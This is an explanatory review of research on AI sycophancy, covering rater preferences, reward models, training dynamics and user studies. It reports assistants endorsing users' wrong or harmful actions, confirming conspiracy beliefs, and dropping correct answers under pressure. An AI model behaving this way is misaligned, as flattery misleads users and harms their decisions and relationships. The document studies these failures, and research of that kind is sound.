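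A contested moral question, such as whether a grown child owes care to a parent who treated them badly, may have no correct answer. An assistant can reasonably lean either way or set out both sides, but presenting one side as settled because the user holds it would be sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues tested for this without deciding who was right. They took 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. On average, the 11 assistants told both parties they were not at fault in 48% of the conflicts. The assistants could only answer "at fault" or "not at fault", so some of these verdicts may have been fair, in conflicts where nobody was much to blame, but an assistant that clears whoever is asking gives the user no information.

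The hardest case is a personal experience that nobody else can check, such as "My boss yelled at me today". An assistant has no grounds to dispute this and is justified in taking the user's word for it. In another of the Meta team's examples, a user has seen five doctors who all found nothing wrong, and concludes that the doctors are incompetent or hiding something. The assistant can accept that the user feels ill without accepting this interpretation. The Meta team's rule is to treat uncheckable claims as grounded in reality unless they have features that would worry a mental health professional, such as a belief that large groups are conspiring against the user. Someone still has to make that judgement, and a mistake can do harm by dismissing a true account of mistreatment or confirming a delusion.

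### The argument that ratings cause sycophancy

The usual explanation of sycophancy blames human feedback. It has four premises:

1. Raters prefer answers that agree with the user.
2. They do so even when the user is wrong.
3. Reward models learn this preference from the ratings.
4. Training with those reward models makes assistants more sycophantic.

Even if raters rewarded agreement only when the user was right, a reward model trained on their ratings could still learn to reward agreement with false claims. Agreement is easy to detect, but judging whether it is warranted often takes knowledge that the model lacks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a general link between agreement and reward. Evidence that raters reward agreement with false claims would therefore strengthen the argument, but the argument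 does not depend on it.

Sharma and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence that raters prefer agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons by 115 people. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and whether an answer matched the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the annotator's choice from all the features at once. It correctly predicted 71% of choices on pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. However, truthfulness also helped an answer win, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

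Cheng and colleagues looked for the same preference in four datasets. Three of them supplied pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice, and the fourth was HH-RLHF, from which they sampled 10,000 pairs. (One of the three, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgements and not people's.)

| Share of answers that | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
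| validate the user's feelings | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| avoid clear guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| accept the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant but small, and there is no difference in framing. The comparison also cannot show whether the validation was appropriate, as it may be for someone asking for advice after a bereavement.

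These differences are small compared with the behaviour they might explain. On everyday advice questions, the assistants that Cheng and colleagues tested validated the user 72% of the time, compared with 22% for people answering the same questions. That 50-point gap is ten times the 5-point gap between preferred and rejected answers to advice questions. Either training greatly amplified the raters' preference, or assistants learned much of this behaviour from something else.

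### Agreement when the user is wrong

Sharma and colleagues tested whether people prefer agreement with a false claim. They collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two answers to each, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Because the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, the experiment measured whether a persuasive falsehood can fool an outsider, not whether people like to hear that they are right.

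The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that agreed with a misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the most detailed test in October 2026, using existing comparisons. They sampled from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name) and Community Alignment, the five-country dataset, and kept conversations in which the user made at least one claim. An AI grader labelled each claim, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested, then placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, producing 41,783 graded instances. The *agreeability gap* is the share of comparisons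 in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Conversations | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
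| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall gaps look small partly because the two answers were often equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest. When the answers differed in agreeableness, raters in the two older datasets, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, modestly preferred the more agreeable one, choosing it about 59% of the time. Raters in Community Alignment chose it between 52% and 53% of the time.

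The Meta team concludes that this preference is concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That fits HH-RLHF, where the gap shrinks from 14.5% on valid factual claims to 3.4% on invalid moral ones. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, since invalid moral claims have the largest gap there. This category is also hard to interpret because the grader labelled each conversation by its least valid claim. A conversation about a moral question may therefore count as invalid because of a factual error.

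A more direct measure is how often the grader judged that an answer should have challenged a claim but didn't. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred answer had this fault in 10.9% of comparisons, and only the rejected answer had it in 8.8%. The difference was 2.3 points in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters also tended to reject answers that needlessly disputed a valid claim. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was less likely to do this by 4.1 points, about twice the difference for unwarranted agreement. Much of raters' apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a reasonable dislike of being corrected when they are right.

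The gap also depended on the user's manner. In Chatbot Arena, when a user made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the gap was −3.5%, so voters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. Gaps were usually larger when users wanted validation or treated the matter as settled, even for valid claims.

The contrast between +23.4% and −2.3% probably reflects who rated and what they believed their job was. Chatbot Arena's voters were real users on an open site. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had made the request themselves. Community Alignment's annotators may have judged more carefully because they were taking part in a project about differences in values. People may reward agreement most when the claim is their own, which would also explain why Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers usually chose the correction. But the datasets also differ in topics and in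 the models that wrote the answers, and none of these studies varied only whose belief was at stake. Community Alignment's American annotators also showed the preference on invalid factual claims, with a gap of +10.1%, though from only 375 comparisons.

All these figures depend on the AI grader. Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers, and the grader matched their majority verdict on inappropriate agreement 92% of the time. All 24 of its errors were false alarms, so it overstates how common inappropriate agreement is. AI graders agreed much less on which of two answers was more agreeable, with any two of the three that the team tried giving the same verdict in only 54% to 61% of pairs. All three still found a positive gap in every dataset, and the smallest was in Community Alignment. Random grading errors would pull the gaps toward zero, so the true preferences may be somewhat stronger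 than the table shows.

All the authors did this work at Meta, which trains its own assistants on human feedback and so has an interest in whether that feedback is to blame for sycophancy. Three of them also helped build Community Alignment, the dataset that performed best. The team has published its code, so others can check the result. Because the team examined the ratings but did not train a model on them, the study cannot show how much sycophancy a 10% gap would produce.

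### Agreement that comes from elsewhere

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also studied two sources of agreement that involve no human rater. One is the *rubric*, the written instructions an AI judge uses to grade answers. They asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics rewarded sycophancy anyway. The one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

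The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with reinforcement learning under each of 20 such rubrics and each of 20 opposite rubrics that played down the same values. After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for models trained to play them down. The gap grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. With a neutral rubric, the rate was 37.9%, so emphasising the values raised it by only about 2 points.

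The researchers picked the 20 values from about 3,600 because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Another 20, picked at random, raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. The experiment shows that well-meant grading instructions can cause sycophancy, but not how often they do in practice. It also means that replacing human raters with AI judges would not necessarily solve the problem.

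The other source is personalisation. Many assistants store facts about a user and add them to the conversation before answering. To test the effect, the team built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages that an AI model wrote in the voices of invented people. Each message was meant to get the assistant to endorse a false or distorted claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the invented person just before their message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different person's profile made little difference. When a long conversation about mathematics and science separated the profile from the message, the total rise was 2.4 points.

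Invented people reveal their preferences more clearly than real ones, so the effect is probably smaller in everyday use. Companies have also released newer models since the 14 in the test. But the experiment did not change the models' training. An assistant can become more sycophantic as soon as it learns who it is talking to, and better ratings would not prevent that unless they also taught the model to handle user profiles.

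Models can also become sycophantic before any preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at every stage of training on three measures of sycophancy: abandoning a correct answer under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and helping the user save face. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and measure, by 4.2 points on average. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points in how often OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions, came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where the reward didn't depend on anyone's approval.

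Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in the same OLMo 3 model. They asked it factual questions, objected to its correct answers, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. Preference training raised the rate from 12% to 32%. The results differ partly because Yang and colleagues used a harder test, with rebuttals of increasing force. On that test, OLMo 3 already gave way about 60% of the time before preference training, which left less room for an increase. Both teams also found that Tülu 3 gave way slightly less after its preference training.

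The rise in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues measured did not come from human raters. In about half of OLMo 3's preference data, a large AI model wrote all the preferred answers and a small one wrote all the rejected answers, because the large model's answers were assumed to be better. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way under pressure. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred cut it to 0.6%. The researchers found no overt examples of sycophancy in the data, and removing the most suspicious pairs barely helped. OLMo 3 had learned sycophancy from slight differences across thousands of ordinary answers.

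Human ratings may still play an indirect part. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the fine-tuning data for the open models they tested came from commercial models that had already gone through preference training. If the people who rated one company's assistant preferred answers that agreed with them, that preference could reach another company's model through this data, before anyone has rated that model's answers.

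## Approval and benefit: when people rate highly what serves them badly

A user's rating of an answer could stand for at least four things. *Pleasure in the moment* is how good the answer feels to read. *Satisfaction with the task* is whether the user thinks the answer did what they asked. The *later informed view* is what the user thinks of the answer once they know its results and anything important they were missing. The *objective outcome* is what happened, such as whether the code ran or the tax return was right. Approval combines pleasure and satisfaction, and benefit depends on the later view and the outcome.

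When people ask for advice about a quarrel, the answer they rate highly may not be the one that benefits them. Suppose Ana lent her brother money, he missed the repayment date, and she raised it in front of their parents at dinner. He walked out. Ana asks an assistant to help her write to him. The assistant could tell her she had every right to speak up and draft a message demanding the money by Friday. Or it could agree that he owes her the money but add that shaming him in front of their parents was a separate matter. It would then draft a message apologizing for that and asking to discuss the loan in private.

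The answer that takes Ana's side is more pleasant to read. Either answer completes the task, since each gives her a message to send. A month later she finds out that her brother had lost his job that week, and she wishes she had sent the apology. The outcome is whether he repaid her and whether they are still speaking.

Her later view and the outcome can also differ. If her brother never mentions the job, Ana may stay pleased with the demand even though she lost the relationship over it. If she sends the apology and he ignores it, the advice may still have been sound. Users usually give a thumbs-up within minutes of the answer, so it can record Ana's pleasure and satisfaction, but at most her guess about her later view and the outcome.

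### Agreement in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which shares several authors with ELEPHANT, tested how agreement affects people in conflicts like Ana's. It first measured how often 11 assistants endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. Its best-known result is that the assistants did so "49% more often than humans". That sounds like a relative increase, but the paper's detailed figures fit a gap of 49 percentage points.

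On open-ended requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, while the assistants' average was 48 percentage points higher, at about 87%. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the human rate was zero by construction and the assistants' rate was 51%. On statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the assistants' rate was 47%. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. The rates for advice questions and harmful acts exclude answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action, which left only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions for the typical model.

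The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict adapted from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of chat with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table compares participants who received endorsement with those who received disapproval.

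| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% (2.04 points) | +43% (1.53 points) | +25% (1.04 points) |
| Willingness to repair | −28% (1.45 points) | −21% (1.03 points) | −10% (0.49 points) |

Participants also rated the quality of endorsing replies about 9% to 15% higher, trusted the model 6% to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones.

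One of the experiments with imagined conflicts also varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply. Participants gave lower ratings to replies they attributed to an AI, but those replies influenced their judgement just as much. So a low rating doesn't mean the reply had little effect on the rater.

The experiments always compared endorsement with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. This suggests that disapproval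 accounts for part of the effect in the *Science* paper, though the two teams measured different attitudes. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read attempts at neutrality as quiet agreement, which makes a neutral reply hard to write.

The other gap is that the experiments measured participants' intentions, but not whether they later apologised or whether an apology would have helped. Some people who described their own conflict may have been in the right, in which case being less willing to apologise is not a harm. The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where outside judges had already found the person at fault.

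Ibrahim and colleagues also had 391 participants discuss a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version of the assistant. Those who got the sycophantic version rated it higher for emotional support and for making them feel valued, by about half to three-quarters of a standard deviation. They did not rate its information and practical advice significantly higher. In another experiment, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without labels, and chose which they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

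These participants could tell pleasure from usefulness when asked about each separately. A thumbs-up doesn't let them make that distinction, so a company that treats it as a sign of good advice may be measuring how well people felt understood.

### More accuracy, less approval

A quarrel rarely has a verifiable right answer, so it is hard to say how much accuracy people give up for agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini and measured both their accuracy and their ratings. The baseline version had no special instructions. For the "objective" version, they told the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. They told the "soft" sycophantic version to validate the user and disagree only gently, and the "hard" one to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

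All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test, but they differed in how often they kept correct answers under pressure. On questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. By the end, the objective version was still right 82% of the time, the baseline 60%, the soft version 45% and the hard version 9%.

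The researchers then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, each with one of the four versions. People rated the objective version lowest. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. It also scored about half a point below the baseline for trust. However, neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures. The baseline was already very agreeable, siding with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on questions where a model unaffected by those views would do so half the time.

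The objective version, which participants liked least, may still have helped them. They became less confident in their opinion in 14% of discussions with it, compared with 4% with the baseline, though the overall difference among the four versions fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Losing some confidence after hearing the other side of a contested question could well be a benefit, though not an obviously enjoyable one.

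A separate group of 198 people wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. An AI grader that was not told which version had given the feedback scored the drafts from 0 to 5. The emails improved by 0.3 points on average. The objective version prompted people to add more text, about 15 words against 7 for the soft version, but the final quality did not differ significantly between versions. The task may have been too easy for better feedback to matter.

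This is weaker evidence for a conflict between accuracy and approval than the paper's title suggests. The accuracy scores came from arguments with a simulated user, the ratings came from discussions of questions with no agreed answer, and the quality scores came from other people's emails. Nobody in the study saw a right answer and a wrong one and preferred the wrong one. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain leave that question open. If tone was the reason, developers could recover much of the lost approval without making the assistant less accurate.

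### Decisions with money at stake

The studies discussed so far compare one kind of AI with another, so they can't show whether people who consult a sycophantic assistant end up worse off than people who consult none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that didn't use AI. The study gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, including dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and estimating a tax bill. Most tasks carried real payments. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

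The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. Yet the gap between the average decisions of people who initially leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The gap should have grown if people had taken the chatbot's advice at face value, and 82% of the 249 researchers asked for a forecast expected it to grow. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations compared with using no AI. This is most likely because the chatbot still supplied useful facts and some counterarguments, and because people allowed for its tendency to agree. Consistent with this, people who used AI less than weekly moved less from their initial leaning.

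The more sycophantic chatbot raised supporting considerations 77% of the time. The extra sycophancy cancelled most of the benefit of ordinary AI advice, leaving the gap between the groups about the same as without AI. People also liked this chatbot slightly less, rating it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on a five-point scale. They rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than the older GPT-4o, by 0.18 points. In these tasks, people's ratings were roughly in line with what served them well.

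The tasks were mostly about money and probabilities, which matters because participants had a financial reason to want good advice and little pride at stake in a tax estimate. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more harm where a person's identity is involved, and give conflicts between people as a possible example. Moving opposed groups closer together is also not a benefit in itself when a task has no correct answer.

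The results fit together better if the effect of added agreeableness on approval depends on how agreeable an assistant already is. Moving from disapproval or strict neutrality to ordinary agreeableness raises ratings. Adding more flattery did not raise them further in one study and lowered them slightly in the other. Users are therefore not pushing companies toward limitless flattery, but a company that makes a typical assistant more candid should expect its ratings to fall, whether or not its users are worse off.

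### What Claude's users rated highly

Experiments can't show how people rate advice that they go on to use in their own lives. In Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations with Claude for evidence. They defined a conversation as having *disempowerment potential* if it could lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote complete romantic messages over dozens of exchanges.

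Severe cases are rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

To find out how users rated such conversations, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 classify more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then compared the thumbs-up share in each category with the average for all rated interactions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions all had above-average thumbs-up shares. The pattern was similar across topics, so it is not just a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

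The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me" or "I regretted it instantly", for example. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average in conversations with signs that users had acted or made judgments against their own values, but it stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief.

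The low ratings after regret are expected, because the classifier identified those cases partly by users' expressions of regret. The false-belief cases are more informative. Most of those users still held the belief, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of it. As far as they knew, the assistant had helped them, so they had no reason to complain. A user rating can therefore record harm only if the user has noticed the harm, blames the answer for it, and is still there to submit a rating.

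These data cannot show how the same user would have rated a more challenging answer, so the above-average ratings may partly reflect the kind of person who seeks validation rather than a preference for the answer itself. Users who leave ratings may also not represent all users, and each rating covered a whole conversation. The classifier was within one severity level of a human label more than 95% of the time, but it could still confuse mild cases with moderate ones. Conversations counted as having "potential" may also have done no harm. The study supports the claim that user ratings fail to flag many risky conversations, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that users want the risk.

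Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would do better than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They had Claude write 3,600 scenarios, such as a user asking for a moral verdict or for confirmation of a doubtful claim, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best of N of them. For comparison, they simulated one selector that always avoided disempowering answers and another that always chose them.

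As N grew, the reward model's choices became neither much more nor much less disempowering. Users' thumbs ratings might have suggested a worse result. But a larger set offers more chances to avoid disempowering answers, and the simulated selector's choices improved as N grew while the reward model's did not. The scenarios were artificial, and the AI grader was inconsistent. It sometimes judged identical advice differently depending on whether the answer added a phrase such as "but you know best".

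### The charge of paternalism

All this assumes that something is wrong when people approve of an answer that doesn't serve them, but an obvious objection is that people should decide for themselves what serves them. Ana may have wanted someone on her side that evening and known that the answer was one-sided. Another user may be tired of making decisions and want to be told what to do, as patients often do with a doctor they trust. If a company discounts these users' ratings because it thinks they should have preferred criticism, it replaces their judgment of what is good for them with its own.

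Some evidence supports the objectors. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found its praise irritating, but people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers and valued the support. The paper concludes that removing sycophancy altogether could be a mistake. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the majority who chose the sycophantic assistant had tried the alternatives and didn't claim its advice was better, so it is hard to say they were fooled.

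Sharma and colleagues accept part of the objection. They don't treat deference as a harm in itself, and they warn that an AI can disempower users by replacing their values with its own, even if it means well. Their test is open to a similar complaint, because its grader could count a direct answer to a moral question as disempowering, and a refusal or a question about the user's values as safe. Someone who asked a plain question might well find the refusal more condescending than an answer.

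The best reply is that the standard should be the user's own later view, not the company's. If Ana learns about her brother's job and wishes she had sent the apology, giving weight to that wish puts her better-informed judgement ahead of her earlier one, which doesn't override her judgement. The Claude users who regretted sending a message said themselves that the words weren't theirs.

People also can't freely choose comfort unless they recognize it as comfort. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the endorsing model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which means many believed they were getting an independent opinion. Those in the choice experiment had compared three short conversations, but they could not know how the advice would turn out or how continued use would affect them. In the same team's three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic version became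 somewhat less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one.

Following the ratings also overrides some users' preferences. Companies pool ratings from many people to train one assistant, and 45% of the people in the choice experiment preferred a neutral or challenging style. An assistant trained on the majority's taste would give them a style they had turned down. Respect for individual choice is a better argument for letting users set the style themselves than for training everyone's assistant on pooled ratings. An assistant can also be kind to Ana about a miserable evening without telling her that she handled it well.

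This reply works only if someone later asks users what they think. Otherwise, the company has to guess what Ana would want if she knew more, and acting on such guesses is what people usually call paternalism. Sometimes even a later opinion won't settle whether a response helped. When a grieving person asks for a few kind words, and no false belief or risky plan is involved, their approval at that moment may be the best evidence of benefit anyone will ever have.

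## How training enlarges a small bias in the ratings

Raters in the older comparison datasets chose the more agreeable of two answers only about 59% of the time. Assistants side with their users far more often than such a mild preference would suggest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit, and when it does not. The paper covers the clearest form of sycophancy, where a user's message reveals a false belief and the assistant can either endorse or correct it.

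### How training reweights answers

With a drift penalty, the ideal trained policy can give the same answers as the starting model, but with probabilities reweighted by reward. Real training approximates this. Shapira and colleagues write the reweighting factor for an answer with reward $r$ as $e^{\beta r}$. Their $\beta$ is one divided by the weight of the drift penalty, so a larger $\beta$ means more optimisation pressure, whereas in the drift-penalty formula above it means less.

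Suppose the starting model endorses a false belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%. Suppose also that 62% of raters prefer the endorsement, which gives every endorsement 0.5 more reward than every correction. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the ratio of endorsements to corrections by $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65. The ratio rises from 30:70 to 49.5:70, so endorsements make up 41% of answers. At $\beta = 4$ the factor is $e^{2}$, or 7.4, and the share reaches 76%, even though the raters are the same and 38% of them prefer the correction.

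If the starting model endorses the belief 1% of the time, $\beta = 4$ raises the share to just 7%. A model that is confident of the facts is partly protected because training has few endorsements to promote, but endorsements still become seven times as common.

Shapira and colleagues state the general rule as a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be above average together. Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that endorses the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Then

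$$\text{change in share of endorsements} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where the covariance runs over the starting model's answers, $p$ is the starting share of endorsements, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average factors $e^{\beta r}$ for endorsements and corrections, and $Z$ is the average factor for all answers. Sycophancy rises exactly when the covariance is positive. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the formula gives $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.65 / 1.19$, or 0.11, which is the rise from 30% to 41%. The term $p(1-p)$ expresses the protection that confidence gives, since it is largest at an even split and almost zero when the model nearly always gives one kind of answer.

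When the pressure is weak, $\beta$ is small and $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$. The change in sycophancy is then roughly $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the gap in mean reward between endorsements and corrections, so sycophancy grows if endorsements score higher on average and shrinks if they score lower.

Best-of-N sampling has the same effect without changing the model. It weights each answer by a power of its rank among the starting model's answers, instead of by $e^{\beta r}$. If every endorsement outscores every correction, best-of-N selects an endorsement whenever at least one of the N candidates is an endorsement. A starting share of 30% therefore rises to $1 - 0.7^N$, which is 76% for N = 4 and over 99% for N = 16. A score gap of 0.01 has the same effect here as a gap of 5. Real scores overlap, so the share usually rises more slowly.

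| Starting share of endorsements | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 4$ | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 7% | 4% | 15% |
| 10% | 15% | 45% | 34% | 81% |
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 76% | 99.7% |

The first two columns of results assume a constant reward gap of 0.5, and the last two assume that endorsements always win.

### From raters' preferences to a reward gap

Optimisation can enlarge a reward gap but doesn't create one. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to *mixed pairs*, in which a rater sees one endorsement and one correction. For each mixed pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the endorsement, which is negative if most raters prefer the correction. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly and there is enough data, the average of these log-odds equals the gap in mean reward. If the formula fits imperfectly, the gap is still guaranteed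 to be positive when the average exceeds a limit set by the size of the misfit.

The average log-odds can be negative even when raters prefer endorsements in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten endorsements beat a correction 62% of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it wins once in a thousand comparisons. Raters then prefer the endorsement in 56% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are −0.25 because near-certain losses count heavily. Very weak pressure would therefore reduce sycophancy. At $\beta = 1$, however, the share of endorsements rises from 30% to 39%, because training nearly eliminates the crude endorsements and makes the tactful ones more common.

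The opposite reversal can also happen. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which every endorsement earns a reward of 1, while most corrections earn 0 and a few earn much more. If one correction in ten earns 5, the average correction earns 0.5, which is 0.5 less than an endorsement. Weak pressure raises the share of endorsements slightly, to 31% at $\beta = 0.2$. At $\beta = 1$ the share falls to 7%, because the best corrections are weighted by a factor of $e^5$, or 148, and outweigh everything else. In the first example, which had the same average gap, the share reached 41%. A company that knows only the average scores of its reward model therefore can't predict what strong training will do, because a few very high-scoring endorsements or corrections can decide the result even if the other kind scores better on average.

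The bias is toward whatever the user believes, so balancing a dataset between two sides of a debate does not remove it. Raters could favour answers that agree with the user both when one user says a medicine works and when another says it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. A supportive answer may seem kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the belief, or the rater may hold the same misconception as the user. Based on the second reason, they conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic models than independent raters will. They don't test this, but if it is right, the problem would affect thumbs-up data, since the person giving the rating nearly always wrote the prompt.

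### Evidence for the mechanism

Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favour endorsing the user, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

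They then split the prompts by the sign of that gap and applied best-of-N to a different model's answers. As the theory predicts, increasing N made endorsements more common on prompts where the reward favoured them and less common on the others. The same model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

The experiments test the link between reward and behaviour much better than the link between raters and reward. Nobody measured the preferences of the raters whose choices trained the three reward models. The instructions may also have made the endorsing answers more encouraging or assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. A few prompts involved no false belief, such as one that asked for the assistant's favourite colour and suggested blue. Since corrections scored higher on most prompts, these results do not imply that training on human comparisons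 must increase sycophancy overall.

Results from other models go in both directions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite an early finding by Sharma, Tong and colleagues that stronger optimisation of Claude 2 against a preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares two pairs of models, each with a shared starting point. Sycophancy fell about tenfold when Meta updated the later training of its 70-billion-parameter Llama model from version 3.1 to 3.3, and rose 3.6-fold when DPO turned Mistral 7B into Zephyr 7B. The covariance rule would produce opposite results like these if one reward was higher for correction and the other for endorsement.

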